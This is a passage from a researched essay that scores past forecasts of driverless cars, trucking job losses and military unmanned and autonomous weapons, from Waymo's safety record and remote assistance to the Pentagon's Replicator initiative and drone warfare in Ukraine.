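This falls to 5% when *m* is about 300 million. So a company would need to drive around 300 million miles without a death to show, at the usual statistical standard, that its cars are less deadly than human drivers. Waymo had driven 270 million by June 2026, 17 years after the project began. Evidence on injuries comes sooner because injuries are much more common, and simulation can expose some faults without any driving. But engineers keep changing the software, and miles driven on an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of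 Technology (MIT), raised this objection to Waymo's safety figures in an interview with Sataua.

In 2017 the consulting firm McKinsey wrote that Level 4 vehicles would probably appear within five years, but that validating them might take years because they had to handle many uncommon situations (quoted in Gizmodo Australia). It expected companies to begin with specific uses in specific places, and the services did develop that way.

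Mapping is one reason self-driving cars are confined to specific places. Before carrying passengers in a new city, Waymo records the lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights in a detailed map, so the car's software mainly has to detect what is moving or has changed. The company has to build a map for each city and keep it up to date, so a service that works in Phoenix can't immediately start in Boston. The map is least useful where workers have just closed a lane. Tesla has said it can do without such maps, which would let it expand much faster if the approach works.

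**Remote assistance** allows a company to start a service before its software can handle every situation. When a car can't work out what to do, it slows down or stops and sends its camera images to a person in an operations centre, who might tell it to ignore a broken traffic light or to turn left instead of right. The car then carries out the instruction. An engineer in the car can do this job during a demonstration, but a service needs enough staff to answer every car promptly at any hour.

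Permits add another delay. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides where driverless cars may run, and the Public Utilities Commission decides who may carry passengers in them. But a permit doesn't guarantee service. In August 2026 the commission approved an expansion of Waymo's territory, and the area covered by the company's reports grew from five counties to 18. Hubbard calls this a statement of intent, since Waymo plans to move in gradually and the data don't show where the rides took place. The freeway ban shows that regulators can also withdraw permission, so forecasters have to allow for setbacks after launch as well as delays before it.

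**Cost per vehicle** matters little for a demonstration, because a company can afford to lose money on one car. The laser scanner alone on Google's early cars cost about $75,000. If a car and its sensors cost $150,000 and last five years, the vehicle costs about $4 a ride at 20 rides a day, or $16 at five, before cleaning, charging and staff. A taxi can spread that cost over many passengers, while a private car is parked most of the time. This helps explain why driverless taxis arrived before the driverless family cars that Baidu and Nissan had promised.

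Taxis can be inefficient too, because they drive some miles without passengers. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California were empty, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. The company may have been adding cars faster than customers or preparing to expand into new areas, but the data don't show which.

A forecaster who has just watched a good demonstration will tend to underestimate this work, because the car already seems to do the job and most of what remains can't be seen from the passenger seat. Some steps also have to happen in order. For example, a company needs to have a thousand cars before it can learn how its remote staff will cope with that many.

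### Does a car with remote help fulfil the promise?

Waymo's critics say it hasn't delivered what companies originally promised. Reimer told Sataua that the service "is not autonomous driving" but highly automated driving with people behind the scenes. Brooks likewise argues that "self-driving" used to mean that the car needed neither a driver aboard nor a remote one, and that people expected to own such cars themselves. He counts three groups who now step in while Waymo's cars are on the road: customer agents whom passengers can call, staff who send instructions to the cars, and gig workers who do jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

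Brooks has an interest in whether Waymo's taxis count as driverless, because one of his 2018 forecasts fails if they do. But his best evidence comes from Waymo, whose service depended on people outside the cars during a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. The cut turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and stationary Waymo cars blocked intersections. The company explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that there weren't enough people to answer them promptly, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo temporarily suspended the service and said it would update the software to act more decisively in power cuts.

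Waymo has arguably kept the promise, because its cars do the driving. Remote staff give advice, but the car steers, brakes and watches for pedestrians by itself. SAE International's standard allows such advice at Level 4, and IIHS puts Waymo's vehicles at that level. The cars also arrive with nobody in them and take passengers where they want to go, which is probably what most passengers understood by a self-driving taxi.

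Remote help is also fairly rare. Hubbard reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about four for every 100 rides. There was one stop every 206 miles, and about 73 an hour across the state. If each took three minutes to handle, an average of four people could cover a fleet of more than 2,000 cars. The actual number of staff must be higher, because requests come in bursts and the count covers only stops. Still, if a large part of the original promise was to remove the labour of driving, Waymo has removed most of that labour. But the rate per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters, so a fleet that drives twice as far will need about twice as much help unless the software improves.

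Whether remote help should disqualify a service depends on what the forecaster promised. Remote help is compatible with Brin's forecast that ordinary people would experience a self-driving car, and with GM's forecast of a driverless taxi service. It would be harder to reconcile with a promise that no person would be involved at all. If remote help disqualifies a service, Brin's error rises from +3 years to at least +9, Urmson's from +1 to at least +7, and GM's from +2.5 to at least +6.5. The other nine errors in the table stay the same, because Honda promised a car with a person in the driver's seat and the remaining eight promises are unfulfilled even if remote help is allowed.

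## What did critics of self-driving vehicles expect, and were they right?

If opponents' errors depend on what they fear, critics who expected self-driving vehicles to take drivers' jobs should have given dates that were too early, and those who expected crashes should have given dates that were too late. Few critics of either sort gave a date of their own, so this is hard to test.

### Four million jobs, but by when?

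*Stick Shift* (2017), a prominent American warning from the Center for Global Policy Solutions, estimated that a rapid switch to autonomous vehicles would probably eliminate more than four million jobs. That is close to the total number of Americans with driving jobs, which was about 4.1 million in census surveys from 2010 to 2014. Of these, 3.1 million drove heavy trucks or delivery vehicles, almost 600,000 drove buses, and almost 340,000 drove taxis or worked as chauffeurs. The estimate measures how many people were exposed if the machines replaced nearly all drivers, not how many would be out of work by any particular year.

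The center reported the companies' "most optimistic predictions", that fully autonomous vehicles would be in regular use within three to five years, but gave no date of its own. In the forecasts its notes cite for this, Ford and Baidu expected to have such vehicles in five years and Tesla in three to eight, while Volkswagen thought they would be common in less than ten and Hyundai in ten to fifteen. The center meant Level 5 vehicles, which still don't exist, so even the later date, March 2022, five years after publication, was at least four and a half years too early.

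The center had doubts about these dates. Late in the paper, it suggests that they partly reflected "an investment and public relations strategy" and notes that a similar prediction from Google in 2013 already looked too optimistic. The executive summary omits these doubts. The paper also begins by stating that more than 30 companies were working on the technology, but ends by stating that more than 30 companies said they were just a few years from the mass market, although Hyundai estimated ten to fifteen years. Vinsel's term "criti-hype" describes the summary and conclusion fairly well, but the paper also contains a good criticism of hype.

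The center's main example was a truck that carried 50,000 beers across Colorado in October 2016. The truck used software from Otto, which Uber had just bought. The trip was a demonstration, made at night in light traffic, and a driver handled the roads at either end. Uber closed its truck programme less than two years later.

The International Transport Forum's *Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport* (2017) did attach years to job losses. The forum is an intergovernmental body, and a hauliers' association, a federation of transport unions and an association of European vehicle makers helped to fund the study. It therefore can't count as an opponent's forecast. It set out four scenarios:

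- **Baseline:** no driverless trucks on public roads for 20 years.
- **Conservative:** a slow introduction from about 2030.
- **Regulated:** driverless trucks on all long-distance routes from 2028.
- **Disruptive:** driverless trucks on half of long-distance routes from 2021, and in cities from 2022.

For each scenario, the forum estimated how many drivers Europe and the United States would need:

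drivers needed = kilometres of freight × drivers per kilometre × (1 − share of freight carried by driverless trucks)

Without driverless trucks, the formula projected 6.4 million driving jobs in 2030. In the two fast scenarios, 3.4 to 4.4 million of those jobs, or 53% to 69%, would be redundant by then. In the conservative scenario, the need for drivers starts to fall only in the early 2030s. The projected loss therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed adoption date. The formula also leaves out the extra freight that cheaper trucks would attract, so the forum thought it probably overestimated the job losses.

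The forum described its scenarios as possible pathways and "not probabilistic forecasts". IRU, the hauliers' association that helped pay for the study, was less careful in its public announcement, *Driverless trucks* (2017). It stated near the top that automated trucks could cut demand for drivers by 50–70% by 2030, a range that came only from the two fast scenarios.

The early date in the disruptive scenario resembles the makers' promises. Most of the studies that the forum reviewed put fully driverless operation between 2025 and 2035, but it thought recent announcements by Uber, Tesla and Ford pointed to an earlier date. Ford had promised driverless cars by 2021. Tesla's chief executive had written that regulators worldwide would want roughly 10 billion kilometres of driving, and Tesla's fleet was adding 5 million a day. At that rate, it would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years,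 which the forum translated into the end of 2021. But this calculation only estimates when Tesla would have enough data to show regulators, and assumes that the car would perform well enough for them to approve it.

The Teamsters, a union with 1.4 million members, expected driverless trucks but gave no date for their arrival. Insurance Journal (2017) reported the union's warning that new rules to speed up the introduction of self-driving trucks could eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs. At a U.S. Senate hearing in September 2017, the union's general secretary-treasurer, Ken Hall, said that trucks without drivers were "what I believe is coming" (*Senate Hearing 115-434*).

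Andrew Yang, who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination on a plan to give every adult a basic income, made a more specific forecast. In MIT Technology Review's *Universal income vs. the robots* (2018), he said the change in trucking was "five to 10 years away", which he attributed to "the experts". He expected a human driver to lead a robot truck at first, and people later to climb into the cab about 15 miles outside a city. CDLLife's *Presidential candidate says driverless trucks will cause ‘mass riots’* reports that he said on Joe Rogan's podcast that drivers would start losing work within six to ten years.

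Yang's timetable was no faster than the industry's. Lior Ron, Otto's co-founder, told a conference in March 2017 that driverless trucks would routinely travel US freeways within a decade, according to Fortune (2017). That decade ends in March 2027, while Yang's ten years end in December 2028.

### What happened to the drivers?

In spring 2025, the American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks it put an observer back in the seat at the truck manufacturer's request. Aurora planned to have hundreds of driverless trucks by the end of 2026. If the whole industry had 1,000, and each did the work of three drivers because it could run without stopping for a driver to sleep, they would replace 3,000 drivers, or about 0.15% of American truck drivers.

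That total has barely moved. Figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey, as reproduced in *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers salary* and officeblues' *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers*, show 2,070,480 heavy-truck drivers in May 2024 and 2,062,040 a year later, a fall of 0.4%. The forum's 2015 estimate of about 2.4 million isn't directly comparable because it included self-employed drivers, whom the employer survey leaves out. According to WageDex, which uses the same survey, drivers' median pay rose 29.6% between 2019 and 2025 before inflation, compared with 24.5% for the median occupation. Official projections show the number of drivers growing 4% by 2034.

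Driverless trucks are too few to explain the recent drop in reported trucking jobs. Truck Driver News' *Truck Driver Jobs Increase in April 2025* (2025) gives 1,609,800 jobs in the trucking industry, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Truck Transportation* gives 1,471,300 for October 2026, which is 138,500 fewer, or about 9%. Some of the gap may come from revisions to the older figure. The counts also include mechanics and office staff and leave out people who drive for retailers and other firms. An analyst quoted in FreightWaves' *Up, then down* attributed weak hiring in 2026 to years of low freight rates and rising costs.

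| Who | What they expected | Where the date came from | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Global Policy Solutions | Over 4 million jobs lost if adoption is rapid | Carmakers: three to five years | Adoption was not rapid; the borrowed date is at least 4.5 years early |
| International Transport Forum, disruptive scenario | Half of long-distance routes open from 2021 | Studies, makers' announcements and consultation | Did not happen |
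| International Transport Forum, regulated scenario | All long-distance routes open from 2028 | The same | Not yet due |
| Teamsters | Hundreds of thousands of jobs at risk | No date | Can't be scored |
| Yang | Change in trucking in 5 to 10 years | Unnamed experts | First trucks came inside the window; mass job losses have not |

Yang's forecast shows why the stage matters. He was right if he meant first real use, since Aurora's trucks arrived about six and a half years after he spoke. If he meant use at scale, there are two years left and very little sign of it. His campaign relied on the second meaning. Axios' *Andrew Yang promises to protect American trucking industry from automation* (2019) reports his claim that at least 3 million truck drivers could lose their jobs without a plan to ease the transition. That is more than all the heavy-truck drivers in the country, so he must have been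 counting delivery drivers too, whose work also includes taking parcels to the door.

Yang has since changed his mind about which jobs would be lost first. South Park Commons' *Is AI about to Tear Society Apart?*, the summary of a podcast interview, says he "got the sequencing wrong" and should have warned management consultants, law graduates and coders instead of truck drivers. The admission is credible because truckers were central to his campaign, though he still expects mass job losses.

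Taxi drivers have more reason to worry than truckers so far. The forum expected trucks to go driverless faster than private cars because removing a truck's driver saves a wage, but it noted that the same is true of taxis. If a full-time driver gives 100 rides a week, Waymo's half a million weekly rides would take about 5,000 drivers. Some of those rides would not have happened without Waymo, so the number of jobs lost is probably smaller.

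### Critics who expected the vehicles to fail

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot then at Duke University, told a Senate committee in March 2016 that companies were rushing out self-driving cars that were not ready for widespread use, and certainly not ready to drive without a human at the wheel. Her claim was about how the cars performed in 2016, and it holds up well. No company opened a driverless service to the public for another four and a half years. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and the employee at the wheel wasn't watching the road.

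Hall made a similar complaint in *Testimony of Ken Hall* (2017), calling the technology "unproven" and arguing that trucks needed separate treatment from cars because their mistakes could be deadlier. He told the senators that Uber had mapped Pittsburgh's streets to the centimetre, yet one of its cars had still gone the wrong way down a one-way street. Troy Clarke, chief executive of the truck maker Navistar, which wanted trucks included in the new law, conceded at the same hearing that trucks are heavier, take longer to stop and have a higher centre of gravity, and that engineers had not yet solved some of the resulting problems.

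Not all safety campaigners opposed self-driving vehicles. Deborah Hersman, who led the National Safety Council, told the committee that automation could be "the game changer" for road deaths, given proper testing and controls.

Crash data since then support Hersman more than those who thought driverless cars would be more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo has a low rate of injury crashes, but that is one company's record, mostly on city streets, and the closure of GM's service and California's freeway ban count against her view. The data don't settle Hall's argument about trucks. A loaded truck weighs up to 80,000 pounds (about 36 tonnes), and driverless trucks have covered too few miles for anyone to compare their rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers.

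The claim that self-driving cars are "not ready" can become outdated. It was true of Google's cars in 2016 but is hard to defend for Waymo's taxis in Phoenix today. A critic who never says what would count as ready can keep repeating the claim without being proved wrong.

### Does the error follow the fear?

The evidence weakly supports the hypothesis. People who feared for jobs repeated dates that were mostly too early, but they took those dates from the makers or from unnamed experts, and often stated them conditionally. No opponent in this group independently predicted mass job losses by a date that has since passed, so there are no cases for testing the strongest version of the hypothesis.

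Dated forecasts from people who expected failure are just as scarce. Brooks predicted in 2018 that no driverless taxi service would let riders choose any pick-up and drop-off point in a major American city before 2032. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, so his date was at least seven and a half years too late, unless the cars' use of remote help disqualifies the service, as he argues. But Brooks is a sceptic who shows no evident wish to restrict the cars, and one forecast can't establish a pattern.

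The Teamsters are a problem for the hypothesis because they had both fears at once. Hall told the same committee on the same day that driverless trucks threatened his members' jobs and that they weren't fit for the road. These claims are compatible, since an employer might buy a truck that isn't safe enough. Both were also reasons for Congress to leave trucks out of the bill, as he wanted. A union in that position benefits if driverless trucks seem imminent and if they seem unfit for the road, so its interest doesn't predict whether it will overestimate or underestimate the technology.

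Chris Spear, who represented trucking companies at the hearing, wanted the bill to cover trucks and expected driverless ones much later than Hall did. He said fully driverless trucks were "decades away" and that his members were short 50,000 drivers. When a senator asked why cars were then only a few years off, Spear replied that trucks have to make complicated deliveries in cities. He was talking about trucks with no steering wheel or pedals, so Aurora's trucks don't prove him wrong. But his answer also served his interests, because he needed senators to stop worrying about jobs.

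### Bargaining before the jobs go

The unions have a good reply to the charge that they raised the alarm too soon. Hall asked Congress to consider the effect on jobs "at the outset of this discussion, not after the fact". Drivers can strike for retraining or severance pay while their employer still needs them, but once trucks drive themselves, a strike costs the company little. A union that waits for proof that the trucks have arrived will have lost most of its bargaining power by then.

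That is a reason to negotiate early, but not to forecast an early date, and early dates can hurt workers. The Center for Global Policy Solutions observed that employers use the threat of mass unemployment from technology to weaken workers' bargaining position, whether or not the threat is real. Early dates may also deter recruits. The International Transport Forum assumed in its faster scenarios that driverless trucks would put off 65% to 80% of would-be new drivers. Someone who believed the most alarming forecasts in 2017 and stayed out of trucking missed years in which drivers' pay rose faster than pay in most other jobs.

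Unions and governments can prepare for driverless trucks without settling on an arrival date. The forum proposed that hauliers buy permits to run the trucks, with the money going to displaced drivers. If the trucks come late, hauliers buy few permits and there are few drivers to compensate. A contract clause guaranteeing severance pay to any driver a machine replaces works the same way, and a union can ask for one now even if it thinks the trucks are twenty years off.

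## What autonomous weapons were promised, and what has been fielded?

The American government missed all the main targets it set for military robots between 2000 and 2023, and Russia met its own only on a generous reading. Most forecasts of driverless cars came from companies that hoped to sell them, whereas forecasts of autonomous weapons often come from the buyer. A defence ministry that promises robots by a certain year can order them, pay for them and write the rules for using them, so its dates should be easier to keep than Ford's or Lyft's.

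Nearly all these targets were for unmanned machines, which means only that nobody is aboard. A person may still steer an unmanned aircraft and fire its weapons by radio, so a government could meet such a target without owning any autonomous weapons.

### A third of the force by 2015

In section 220 of *Public Law 106–398*, passed in 2000, the U.S. Congress set goals for the armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far behind enemy lines, unmanned by 2010 and a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Congress set aside $100 million for demonstrations and asked for cost estimates running to 2030.

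Remote-controlled machines counted toward the goals, but only if troops could recover and reuse them. That requirement ruled out missiles, and it would also rule out most of the attack drones now flying in Ukraine, which destroy themselves on impact.

For aircraft, Congress had in mind a small fleet made up of the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft and at least 30 unmanned ones that could get through working air defences. If there were 60 crewed aircraft, 30 unmanned ones would be a third of the total. At the end of 2010 the United States had no unmanned aircraft of this kind in service. Boeing's X-45A prototype had dropped a test bomb in a 2004 demonstration. The armed Predators and Reapers then in regular use over Afghanistan were slow and easy to shoot down, so they could operate only where the enemy had little air defence.

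The Navy kept trying to build a carrier-based strike drone after the deadline. In *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy defence secretary, and her speechwriter Aaron Sherman recall watching the Navy lower its requirements for the drone. In 2016 the Pentagon turned the project into an unmanned tanker for refuelling other aircraft. Hicks and Sherman cite analysts who blamed resistance within the Navy, but they allow that the decision may have been the wisest one for that programme.

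The ground goal covered a third of the Army's "ground combat vehicles", which Congress defined as those the Army would buy through one programme, Future Combat Systems. The Pentagon cancelled that programme in 2009, so the goal, read literally, applied to a fleet that would never exist. The Army also missed the goal under the ordinary meaning of "ground combat vehicles". Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says* quotes the Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, who conceded before the deadline that the target was "pretty aggressive" and had proved too expensive and too technically difficult. The Army had found ground robots useful for some jobs, such as dealing with roadside bombs.

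The armed forces have met neither goal. As of December 2026, the aircraft goal is almost 16 years overdue and the vehicle goal almost 11, counting from the end of each deadline year. The missed goals are weaker evidence of overstatement than General Motors' promise to investors, because Congress was setting goals rather than predicting that the armed forces would reach them. Legislators sometimes set a target they expect a reluctant service to miss, in order to push it further than it would otherwise go.

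### Fighters without pilots

The Pentagon's 2005 roadmap for unmanned aircraft was closer to a forecast. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Combat Without Fighter Pilots?* highlighted a graph on page 74 that showed unmanned aircraft starting to take over work from F-15, F-16 and F-14 fighters between 2020 and 2025. They might fly "counterair" missions, against enemy aircraft, as early as 2020. Between 2025 and 2030 they would work alongside newer fighters. The magazine called this a surprise because people had thought unmanned air combat was much further off.

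American companies first flew prototypes of the Air Force's planned unmanned fighters in August and October 2025. The aircraft were still in testing when the first five-year window ended, so the Pentagon missed it. That window is a fairer test than "as early as 2020", which is hard to score because it gives only the earliest date the planners thought possible.

By 2025 Ukraine was shooting down Russian attack drones with small, cheap interceptor drones. This is counterair work by unmanned aircraft, and a generous reader could count it as fulfilling the roadmap. But the roadmap was about American machines doing the work of an F-15, and chasing propeller-driven drones is only a small part of that work.

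### Russia's 30%

Accounts differ on Russia's target, which people often cite as a plan to make 30% of its forces robotic by 2025. In December 2014, Deputy Defence Minister Pavel Popov told the military newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda that the ministry had approved a programme to create advanced military robotics by 2025, according to Sputnik's *Russia Approves Program to Develop Military Robots* (2014). About a year later, *Russia Aims to Have 30% of its Combat Power to be Robotic* (2016) gave the target as about 30% of Russian "combat power", counting both remotely controlled and robotic platforms, and attributed its approval to the Military Industrial Committee. In *Metal Warriors* (2017), the 30% is a share of military equipment.

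Russia may have kept one of these promises and broken the other. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* estimates that unmanned systems now carry out up to 80% of Russian fire missions. If "combat power" means the share of fire missions, that estimate puts Russia far past 30%.

Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia’s growing combat ground robot fleet* reports Defence Minister Andrei Belousov's statement that Russian forces received "several hundred" unmanned ground systems in 2024 and planned to receive about ten times as many in 2025. The most common at the front is the Kuryer, a tracked vehicle that carries up to 200 kilograms and that a soldier steers from 3 to 10 kilometres away. At least 50 were in the combat zone by late 2024. Even several thousand unmanned ground systems would be far less than 30% of an army's tanks, guns, trucks and aircraft.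 Russia could reach 30% only by counting each small flying drone as one item, the same as a tank.

"Robotic" is also a poor description of the machines that added most to Russia's "combat power", since a person flies many of them by hand. The 2016 wording still covers these because it includes remote control. A reader who mistook the target for a forecast of autonomous weapons would wrongly think that forecast had come true.

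### Replicator

Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator initiative on August 28, 2023. She promised that within 18 to 24 months the U.S. Department of Defense would field "attritable, autonomous systems at a scale of multiple thousands" in several domains, such as air and sea. "Attritable" means cheap enough to lose. Hicks wanted to use large numbers of small machines to counter China's ability to build more ships and missiles than the United States. Her promise set a quantity and an August 2025 deadline for fielding, so it is much easier to test than Russia's.

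Hicks's staff had looked for suitable machines already in the budget and judged the goal ambitious but realistic. They had not yet chosen which machines to buy. Hicks and Sherman acknowledge that the public announcement had other purposes too. They saw "significant deterrence value" in letting China know the timetable, and they wanted to spur industry, Congress and the Pentagon's own bureaucracy to act. Hicks therefore had reasons to publish an early date even if it was likely to slip, though this doesn't show that she doubted it.

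Two witnesses at a congressional hearing in October 2023 expected the Pentagon's Replicator initiative to miss its two-year schedule. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, saw little evidence that the Pentagon and its suppliers could field thousands of useful machines in that time, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, testified that the Pentagon's purchasing system could meet that timetable only in very limited circumstances, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing, *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

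Hicks approved the first group of machines in December 2023, and troops began receiving them in May 2024. The budget was about $1 billion over two years. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* puts the price of the Switchblade 600, one of the chosen weapons, at well over $100,000. At $100,000 each, $1 billion would buy 10,000. The budget was therefore roughly in line with a promise of several thousand, even though some of it paid for software and boats.

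The Pentagon used "autonomous" loosely, as its choice of machines shows. The Switchblade 600 and Anduril's Altius-600 are loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving at a target, and an operator makes the final decision to attack with the Altius. The Ghost-X and the C-100 are scout drones. Even if every one of the thousands of drones had arrived on time, the Pentagon would not have had thousands of autonomous weapons as its own directive defines them.

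#### How many arrived?

In August 2024 Hicks said the initiative was "on track", according to the U.S. Department of Defense, and she repeated this in January 2025, shortly before she left office. In June 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress it had made "enormous strides" towards fielding several thousand, but neither he nor Hicks gave a count in these statements.

The count came from T.S. Allen, an Army officer who had directed the first phase of Replicator. At an event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), ten days before the end of August 2025, he said his team had delivered "hundreds of drones" and put "thousands more on contract". He had left the job a couple of months earlier, so his count is as of about June.

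Much of the later coverage relies on Allen's recollection. The Congressional Research Service attributes its statement that the Pentagon had fielded "only hundreds" by summer 2025 to one former defence official, and links to the Brookings event. Responsible Statecraft cites the Congressional Research Service, so neither publication independently confirms his account.

Two news reports give some separate support for a figure in the hundreds. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* cites several current and former officials who suggested such a figure around the time of the deadline. The Washington Times (2025), which interviewed a dozen people, also concluded that the Pentagon seemed to have fielded only hundreds. But the Pentagon keeps the exact number secret. Its inspector general evaluated whether the first group of machines met the needs of American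 forces in the Pacific, but released no part of the resulting study, *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025). Hicks and Sherman themselves "cannot say for sure" whether industry delivered enough in time.

The Pentagon very probably missed the date, but nobody outside it can say by how much. The delay was a few months if the thousands of systems on contract reached the troops by the end of 2025, and about two years if they are still arriving in 2027.

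#### Why it fell short

Some of the causes also held back driverless cars. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Responsible Statecraft, reported that some of the machines were unreliable, some were too expensive or slow to make in quantity, and some "existed only as a concept" when the Pentagon chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command many different drones at once, which a company doesn't need when it demonstrates a single drone. Responsible Statecraft belongs to the Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained American military, but Aditi Kumar, who helped to run Replicator, has conceded part of this. She said at Brookings that the team had deliberately chosen some new systems that might not be ready in two years, because new suppliers need a first order before they can grow.

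The Washington Times reported other explanations. Some people blamed the ordinary purchasing rules, others blamed California wildfires that may have disrupted factories, and one former official said the Trump administration had given Replicator low priority because it was a Biden project. Congress also failed to pass a regular defence budget for 2025. A well-informed forecaster might miss a date for these reasons, but several were foreseeable. Late budgets and slow purchasing are normal at the Pentagon, and Greenwalt had pointed to the purchasing system two months after the announcement.

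#### The case for Replicator

Allen called the result "sort of mission accomplished", because the orders had been placed and the drones were coming off the assembly line. He described an Army brigade commander who had no modern drones when he took over and a year later considered the Replicator drones among his most lethal weapons. The commander's staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing.

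Hicks and Sherman put more weight on how the Pentagon buys weapons. Normally one office confirms that a weapon meets a military need and then passes the file to the next, a process that can take one to two years. Replicator's staff ran these steps at the same time and finished them between late September and December 2023. More than 30 companies won contracts, and three-quarters of them were not traditional defence suppliers. In July 2025 Congress approved far more money for similar weapons, and Hicks and Sherman estimate that $4 billion to $8 billion of it will expand what Replicator started. In November 2025 the Army said it wanted to buy at least a million drones within two to three years.

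The second aim that defenders cite was set before Replicator missed the first. When Hicks announced the goal, she said that the "replication" was about the method as well as the machines. It is harder to know how much of the later spending to credit to Replicator, because the war in Ukraine also made it clear that the United States needed more drones.

Hicks promised that troops would have thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025, but the best evidence is that they had hundreds. Weapons contracts don't change this, because under the Pentagon's own directive, a contract for a weapon doesn't count as fielding it. The Pentagon has since moved the work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of Special Operations Command. According to Responsible Statecraft, the group has two more years to meet the initiative's goals.

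### Drones that people fly in Ukraine

Replicator's target was small compared with drone use in Ukraine, the war that inspired it. Observers cited by the Congressional Research Service estimated that Ukraine was using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month, some costing as little as $300. Hicks and Sherman note that critics in 2023 thought their goal unrealistic, but that Ukraine, Russia and Iran have since routinely made tens of thousands of such drones a month. Building drones by the thousand was therefore feasible in 2023 for a country that urgently needed them and would accept simple ones.

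In the most common arrangement, a pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and steers the drone into the target. Because the pilot chooses what to hit and controls the drone until impact, it isn't an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition.

Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, says that drones cause up to 70% of losses of weapons and equipment in the war, a figure that the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) repeats. The figure comes from one side of the war, and outsiders can't inspect most of the wrecks to check it. It measures equipment destroyed, while CSIS's 80% concerns Russian missions flown or fired, including those that miss. Both figures support the claim that unmanned weapons are in use at scale, but neither separates drones that a person steers all the way from drones with software that takes over, so they aren't evidence about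 autonomous weapons.

### Why jamming made autonomy useful

A pilot needs a radio link to send commands to the drone and another to receive its pictures. The enemy can break the first by broadcasting noise on the same frequency. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a jammer close to the target has a great advantage over a pilot far away:

jammer's strength ÷ pilot's strength = (jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (pilot's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

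A drone's pilot can lose control in the last few seconds of an attack, when it matters most. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 200 metres from a tank with a jammer on its roof, and both transmitters have the same power, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 50² = 2,500 times as strongly as the pilot's. Even without jamming, the video feed tends to fail at about the same moment, because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone drops towards the ground.

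Terminal guidance gets round jamming. The pilot marks the target on the screen while the radio link still works. The software then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone to keep the patch in the centre. This needs no radio signal, so there is none to jam.

In July 2024 Max Makarchuk, who led work on AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology agency, told Reuters that most units' piloted drones were hitting 30% to 50% of their targets, and that new pilots might hit only 10%. He thought AI could raise this to around 80%. Going from 40% to 80% would halve the number of drones needed for each hit, from 2.5 to 1.25. Makarchuk's job was to promote the technology, and the 80% was a prediction, so the true gain may be smaller, though even half of it would save a lot of drones.

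Both armies also get around jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that receive the pilot's commands through a long fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag, but it keeps a person in control throughout the flight. Radio-controlled drones lose contact with their pilots sooner as jammers cover more ground. If a drone loses contact before its pilot has seen a target, terminal guidance can't help, and the drone is useful only if it can find a target itself.

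### Drones that guide themselves, and drones that choose

Terminal guidance was in combat use by October 2024, when a Ukrainian deputy defence minister told Reuters that Ukraine's forces were using dozens of domestically made AI systems to get drones to their targets without a pilot. In July 2025 the drone-software company Auterion announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. If the kits arrived and the troops fitted them, that is use at scale by most standards, but the figure is Auterion's own and covers planned deliveries, not attacks.

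McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, reports that Russia and Ukraine have used drones with AI that recognises targets, navigates and guides the drone in. Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, no operator any more"), quote someone who was delighted that the AI could detect a target from a kilometre away and put a square on it when the pilot might not see it at all. The weapon is still semi-autonomous if the pilot then decides whether to attack. But if software can draw a square around every vehicle in view, it needs only a selection rule to choose a target itself.

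Ukraine and Russia have both reportedly fielded autonomous weapons. The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in October 2023 that its drones had carried out attacks without human involvement, on a small scale. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. Saker had a product to sell, and the agency, which had found an American Nvidia computer in the drone, had an interest in showing that Russia was evading Western export controls.

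These claims are very hard to check. Investigators who examine a captured drone can learn that its software is able to choose a target, but not whether it did so in a particular attack. The same drone may also operate autonomously on one flight and under a pilot's control on the next. Video of a strike looks much the same whether the software or a pilot chose the target. In 2021, United Nations experts left it similarly unclear whether the Turkish Kargu-2 had chosen its own targets in Libya.

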